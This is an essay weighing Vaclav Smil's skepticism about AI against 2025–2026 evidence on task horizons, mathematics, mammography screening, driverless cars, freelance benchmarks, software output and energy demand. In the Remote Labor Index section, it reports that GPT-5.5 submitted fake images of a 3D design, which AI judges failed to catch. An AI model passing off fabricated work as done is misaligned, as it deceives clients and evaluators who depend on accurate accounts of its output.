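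Progress is hardest to measure where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but it cannot check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Even so, METR rated the best recent designs borderline acceptable, up from clearly unacceptable a year earlier.

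Smil's forecast that AI would need "decades and generations" has done badly on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has a growth rate for judgment to compare with his.

### When the growth will end

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years, and to a forty-year career in about three and a half years. The measured trend must end eventually, if only because METR would be unable to find people to time on tasks that long.

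Thorstad uses this kind of arithmetic to argue against the singularity. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take 20. People who predict an intelligence explosion usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is actually a little over 8 billion.

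Growth that starts out exponential often flattens into an S-curve, or sigmoid, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts this but denies that it helps anyone predict when AI will slow down. He collects forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installations. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's data, and the next model released did better than the curve predicted.

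Alexander writes that someone who understands the process behind a trend can better predict when it will end. Engineers, for example, could have estimated the top speed that a given kind of aircraft engine would reach. For a trend that nobody understands, he suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it survives another t years is T / (T + t). Counting AI's rapid progress from 2019 gives T = 7, so that progress has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

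How long Lindy's law predicts a trend will last depends heavily on the starting date. METR's data show faster growth since about 2023, and counting from then gives the faster pace only an even chance of lasting three more years. The law also supports Smil outside computing. Steam turbines have improved by about 1.5 percent a year for a century, so the best guess under Alexander's own rule is that they will keep improving slowly.

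Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI could offset this by doing the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available evidence on this, although Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

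Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three steps. Better models do more research work, that work produces more progress only if there are enough chips for experiments, and that progress has to produce better models. He thinks METR's finding rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks, since extra research work has already doubled the pace of progress. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and some new methods may only work on larger models. Thorstad's objection applies to the last step, where each improvement may take more effort than the one before. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the gains from better models will outweigh any such increase in effort.

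### Whether AI can speed up the slow sectors

By Smil's own arithmetic, AI could matter a great deal without a singularity. If it raised growth in some field from 2 to 3 percent a year, fifty years would multiply the result by 4.4 instead of 2.7. In some fields, however, physical limits allow little further improvement. After another century of 1.5 percent annual gains, a turbine that now turns 40 percent of its heat into work would have to produce more energy than it took in, which is impossible however intelligent its designer.

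Drug discovery, which Smil lists among the slow sectors, has no such obvious ceiling, but it has been getting less productive. Thorstad cites figures showing that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, a fall of at least 7 percent a year.

So far AI has helped more at the beginning of drug development than at the end. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of these drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, no better than the rate for other drugs. The sample was small, but AI would have to do better in the second phase to reverse the long decline, because most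 drugs fail for lack of effect.

Trials also take time that a computer can't remove. Suppose a new drug needs four years in the laboratory and six years of trials and review. If AI did all the laboratory work overnight, the drug would still take six years. Patients would gain a lot, but it would be a one-time saving of 40 percent, not a faster rate of growth. To change the rate, AI would have to keep finding better drugs or make trials shorter by predicting their results.

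According to figures Thorstad cites, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 percent. AI can propose new varieties of wheat in an afternoon, but breeders have to wait a season to see how they grow.

### The electricity AI needs

Physical limits could also slow AI itself. In his early 2026 webinar, Smil cited forecasts that data centers would require about 50 gigawatts of new electrical capacity in the United States by 2030, and about 100 gigawatts worldwide. According to Fundación Bankinter, he said that one gigawatt is roughly what a city of a million people in a rich country uses. This is the right order of magnitude, since Americans use about 1.4 kilowatts each, counting industry.

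Official forecasts from before the webinar are somewhat lower. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency expected data centers' worldwide electricity use to rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. The increase equals 60 gigawatts of constant use, about 27 of them in the United States. Capacity has to exceed average use, so these numbers are closer to Smil's than they look. A 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the US government gave a wide range for American data centers, an increase equal to 17 to 46 gigawatts of constant use from 2023 to 2028.

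Smil's own history of nuclear power casts doubt on the webinar summary's claim that the expansion is almost unprecedented. Fifty gigawatts running all year would produce 438 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of current American generation. Spread over five years, that is growth of about 2 percent a year, while American generation grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s. Unlike in the 1960s, the country has had little recent practice at expanding its supply. Smil's stronger argument is that data centers cluster in a few regions, where they strain the local grid and water supply even if the national total is manageable.

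He is also right that small nuclear reactors won't fill the gap by 2030, though the summary's arithmetic is loose. At 50 megawatts each, the United States would need 1,000 reactors to supply 50 gigawatts, and the world would need 2,000, so the summary's "thousands" fits only the worldwide figure. Some designs are much larger. Ontario's public utility is building a 300-megawatt reactor, and the United States would need 167 of that size. But the utility doesn't plan to finish its first until around 2030, so even 167 couldn't be built by then.

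Smil considers gas turbines the quickest option and says that wind and solar power cannot supply constant electricity without storage on a scale that does not yet exist. Falling battery prices weaken that objection each year. He also concedes that chips and software will become more efficient by an unknown amount, so today's forecasts could be too high. If algorithms really improve sixfold a year, the electricity needed for a given task will drop quickly. But AI companies have so far used such savings to train better models and answer more questions, and their total consumption has kept rising.

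Smil would rather save energy than build more power stations. He says that food accounts for about 30 percent of the world's energy use and that people waste about 40 percent of the food. On those figures, wasted food takes 12 percent of all energy, or about 2,200 gigawatts. That is many times what the new data centers would need, even after allowing for the fuel that power stations lose as heat. But much of that waste would be hard to prevent, and throwing away less food in Madrid does not free up electricity for a data center in Virginia.

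## What AI has done since the book

Smil finished his book in 2022, so events have tested some of what he wrote about AI. In a later essay for Pictet, he also made two claims that can be checked, one about language models and one about Kurzweil.

| Smil's statement | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks struggle with high-school competition mathematics | Overtaken | Gold-medal scores in 2025, major new theorems in 2026 |
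| Networks are brittle and lack common sense | Partly overtaken | Very good at unfamiliar puzzles, less reliable at office work |
| Progress will take decades and generations | Overtaken where a computer can check the answer | Rapid gains in mathematics and coding |
| AI has not taken over medical diagnosis | Still holds | AI helps radiologists but does not replace them |
| Driverless cars are not everywhere | Still holds | They are a tiny share of all cars |
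| Language models will not transform society, crime or politics | Cannot yet be judged | Smil gave no date or measure |
| Kurzweil's forecasts are fantasy | Cannot yet be judged | The earliest date is 2029 |

### Mathematics and the other faults

Smil's claim that neural networks struggle with problems high-school competitors routinely master no longer holds. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, within the contestants' time limit. Each scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the 630 contestants won. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI asked former medalists to mark its own.

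Sixteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question in mathematics. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple formula. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so the proof does not show that Claude could have found the approach alone.

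Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest model also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, translating it into a form that a computer can check. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) rightly distinguishes this from discovery, since mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

It is less clear that the other faults on Smil's list have disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A system that failed whenever it met something new could not score that high. But a high score on puzzles is little evidence about bias, and models still make mistakes in ordinary work that a careful employee would avoid.

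### Breast screening

Smil's example of medical AI was finding breast cancer in x-rays, and the Swedish MASAI trial has since tested this in routine screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice in Sweden. In the second, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

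Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. AI also cut the number of readings by 44 percent, while false alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent.

Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these are tumors that the screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI was no worse, which was all the trial was designed to show.

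Some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed anyone, and the trial has not shown that AI prevents deaths. The reduction in work also depends on two radiologists normally reading each scan, and American clinics commonly use one. Still, the trial is much better evidence for medical AI than anything Smil discusses, and his story of IBM's retreat from health care does not outweigh it.

He is still right that good test results do not guarantee a useful product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

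### Driverless cars

Forecasters in the 2010s repeatedly promised that fully self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020 and that people would read or sleep in their own cars on the way to work, according to the passage Novel Investor quotes.

Self-driving cars now operate as taxis in certain cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Its service has been growing quickly, but its fleet of about 2,500 cars in late 2025 made up fewer than one in every 100,000 vehicles in the United States.

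The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes Chris Urmson, who once led the Google project that became Waymo, as saying that driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years." Waymo's progress is compatible with that forecast.

Smil was therefore right to mock the date, but driverless cars do not belong in the same category as the hyperloop, because people pay to ride in them every day. The remaining obstacles are social as well as technical. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points to public resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers.

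### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's dates for longevity (2029 to 2035) and the singularity (2045) have not arrived, so Smil's ridicule is itself a forecast.

The earlier date looks very difficult to meet. A treatment in wide use in 2029 would probably have to be in human trials already. Even if it worked, researchers would need several years of death records to see that the risk of dying had stopped rising with age. More treatments could reach patients by 2035, but aging involves many organs and diseases, and treating one of them would not stop the overall risk from rising.

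Smil writes in his Pictet essay that by 2023 American life expectancy had declined to its lowest level in two decades. But the low point came in 2021, during the pandemic, and by 2023 life expectancy had recovered by about two years. The fall and the recovery had little to do with AI, so they are not evidence for or against Kurzweil.

### Freelance projects and office work

Smil's distinction between invention and innovation matters most for adoption. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring adoption than a mathematics test does, because its scores depend on whether a client would accept the work.

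The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must complete the work. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

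The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, while the next two models in its comparison scored about 21 percent.

This rise reflects better organization and more spending as well as better models. For the July tests, the evaluators added a second agent that played a demanding client and sent faulty work back. They also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for its rivals. A customer could use the same arrangement, so the improvement is real.

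The evaluators also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges overrated one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a three-dimensional design. A judge could detect the fakes only by opening and inspecting the design file. A client who hires an agent would need the time and skill to make the same kind of check.

The top score has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more before reaching the maximum. Hinchcliffe also warns that 41.3 percent is not the share of the world's jobs that AI could take. The index covers a selection of remote projects, and a job usually includes talking with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes.

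AI has changed what clients ask for on Upwork. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Those projects may be unusual, so the finding does not show that freelancers as a whole have gained.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that meets about two-thirds of the requirements may still save time, but someone has to find and fix the rest.

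### More code than software

Software is the best place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early and computers can test much of the code it writes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise to match.

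Both figures could be true. Suppose writing code takes 36 of every 100 hours that go into a release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the total to 77, which allows 30 percent more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases could rise by only 56 percent until people shortened the other 64 hours.

Those hours go to deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records an Ars Technica report on a study that found human review had absorbed the gains in coding efficiency.

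Smil would see this as plenty of invention with less innovation. Still, 30 percent more releases is a large gain by the standards of the industries he studies, where a gain that size would take 13 to 26 years at growth of 1 to 2 percent a year. The number of releases also doesn't measure quality. Some of the additional code may have improved existing programs, and some of the additional releases may be programs that nobody wants.

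### Revenue, losses and commitments

AI companies have found many paying customers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

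Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would take about 13 years to add up to that much. If annual revenue doubled every year from that pace, it would take three years. The commitments therefore make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly, but its revenue growth from one quarter to the next has already slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent.

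Revenue shows that customers consider the product worth trying at the current price, but not that it helps them get more done. A company that sells at a loss has also not yet shown that customers would pay the full cost. Losses do not show that the product is useless, since a growing company often spends ahead of its income.

Spending commitments are even weaker evidence, because they mostly reflect the builders' confidence. American utilities were also confident when they ordered nuclear reactors that they later canceled. AI Forecast Ledger also records a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections. That is a missed financial forecast, but investors can lose money on a technology that changes society or make money on one that does little for malnutrition or any other problem on Smil's list.

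### Fast machines and slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues agree with Smil about adoption but not about the technology. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly the models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain how their position differs from two others. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others answer only that drugs would still have to pass years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept the second group's point but also ask how to make trials faster, for example by testing drugs partly in computer simulations or reforming the agencies that approve them.

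Like the second group, Smil usually stops after showing that an obstacle is large, and treats its size as a reason to lower expectations. The Walrus criticized his work on energy for the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues' approach is more useful to a hospital or a government, because some obstacles are rules and habits that people can change. New rules can't reduce the drag on a supersonic airplane, but a hospital can reorganize its screening in a few years.

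Smil would probably support some of the reforms Kapoor and colleagues want, since he asks for more effort to spread things that already work. But he thinks AI has succeeded mainly at fairly easy tasks, and that view has held up poorly. Their argument does not rely on it, so evidence against it, such as the Riemann proof, does not weaken their case.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) gives another reason to expect slow change. He argues that AI could be humanity's last invention only if people could pass on all practical know-how digitally and automate responsibility as well as thinking. He expects people who can deliver results to become more valuable as intelligence gets cheaper. His argument fits the Swedish trial, where radiologists still had to decide what to do about each mammogram. It is less convincing for work such as testing a program, where a computer can check the result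 and it matters little who takes responsibility.

### If AI does the research

The main argument against this view is that AI could soon do AI research, improve itself rapidly and then help remove the obstacles to progress in other fields. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most striking version in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

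If they are right, the delays in software might become much shorter. AI could write and review code, and companies might trust it with both tasks. It could also plan a hospital's reorganization or prepare an application to a drug regulator.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. They extend several trends forward, and the simpler methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

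Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large an acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly, may have made errors and have not established why the model was wrong. The unexpectedly fast result is a good reason to expect faster progress, but the model has just failed too badly to be a good guide to the exact month.

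METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some more direct evidence. In a small pilot, METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either an older or a newer model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a single task with an easily measured result. When Kapoor and colleagues had agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

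The forecasters made detailed predictions about the following years in their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. Its overestimate of the speed of progress was much smaller than Smil's error in the other direction.

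Their dates have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts very little in August, but the forecasters shortened them sharply in November. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but anyone making a ten-year plan should allow for another large change.

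Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and they want the industry to pause. Smil usually explains hype by saying that promoters exaggerate to sell, but that does not fit this group.

Some delays would remain even if the forecast came true. The researchers in the Swedish trial had to wait about two years after each screening to count the cancers it had missed. A superhuman researcher could not have made those cancers appear sooner, even if it had designed a better program in the meantime.
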